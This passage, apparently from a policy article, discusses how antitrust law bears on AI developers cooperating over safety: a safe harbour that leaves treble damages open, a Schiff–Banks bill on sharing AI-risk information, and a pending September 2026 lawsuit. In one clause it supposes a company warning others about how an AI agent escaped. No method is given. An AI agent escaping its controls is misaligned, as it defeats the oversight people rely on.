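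Like a business review letter, this safe harbour would still let private plaintiffs claim treble damages. Congress would have to close that gap, but legislators have so far focused on other matters. A bill from Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, concerns sharing information about AI risks. Protecting such sharing would make it safer for one company to warn the others about how an agent escaped, but it would not settle whether they may all promise to adopt the same control in response.

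Private plaintiffs have already gone to court over cooperation among the leading developers. However, *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in September 2026 and still pending, concerns an alleged agreement to slow development rather than a safety standard.
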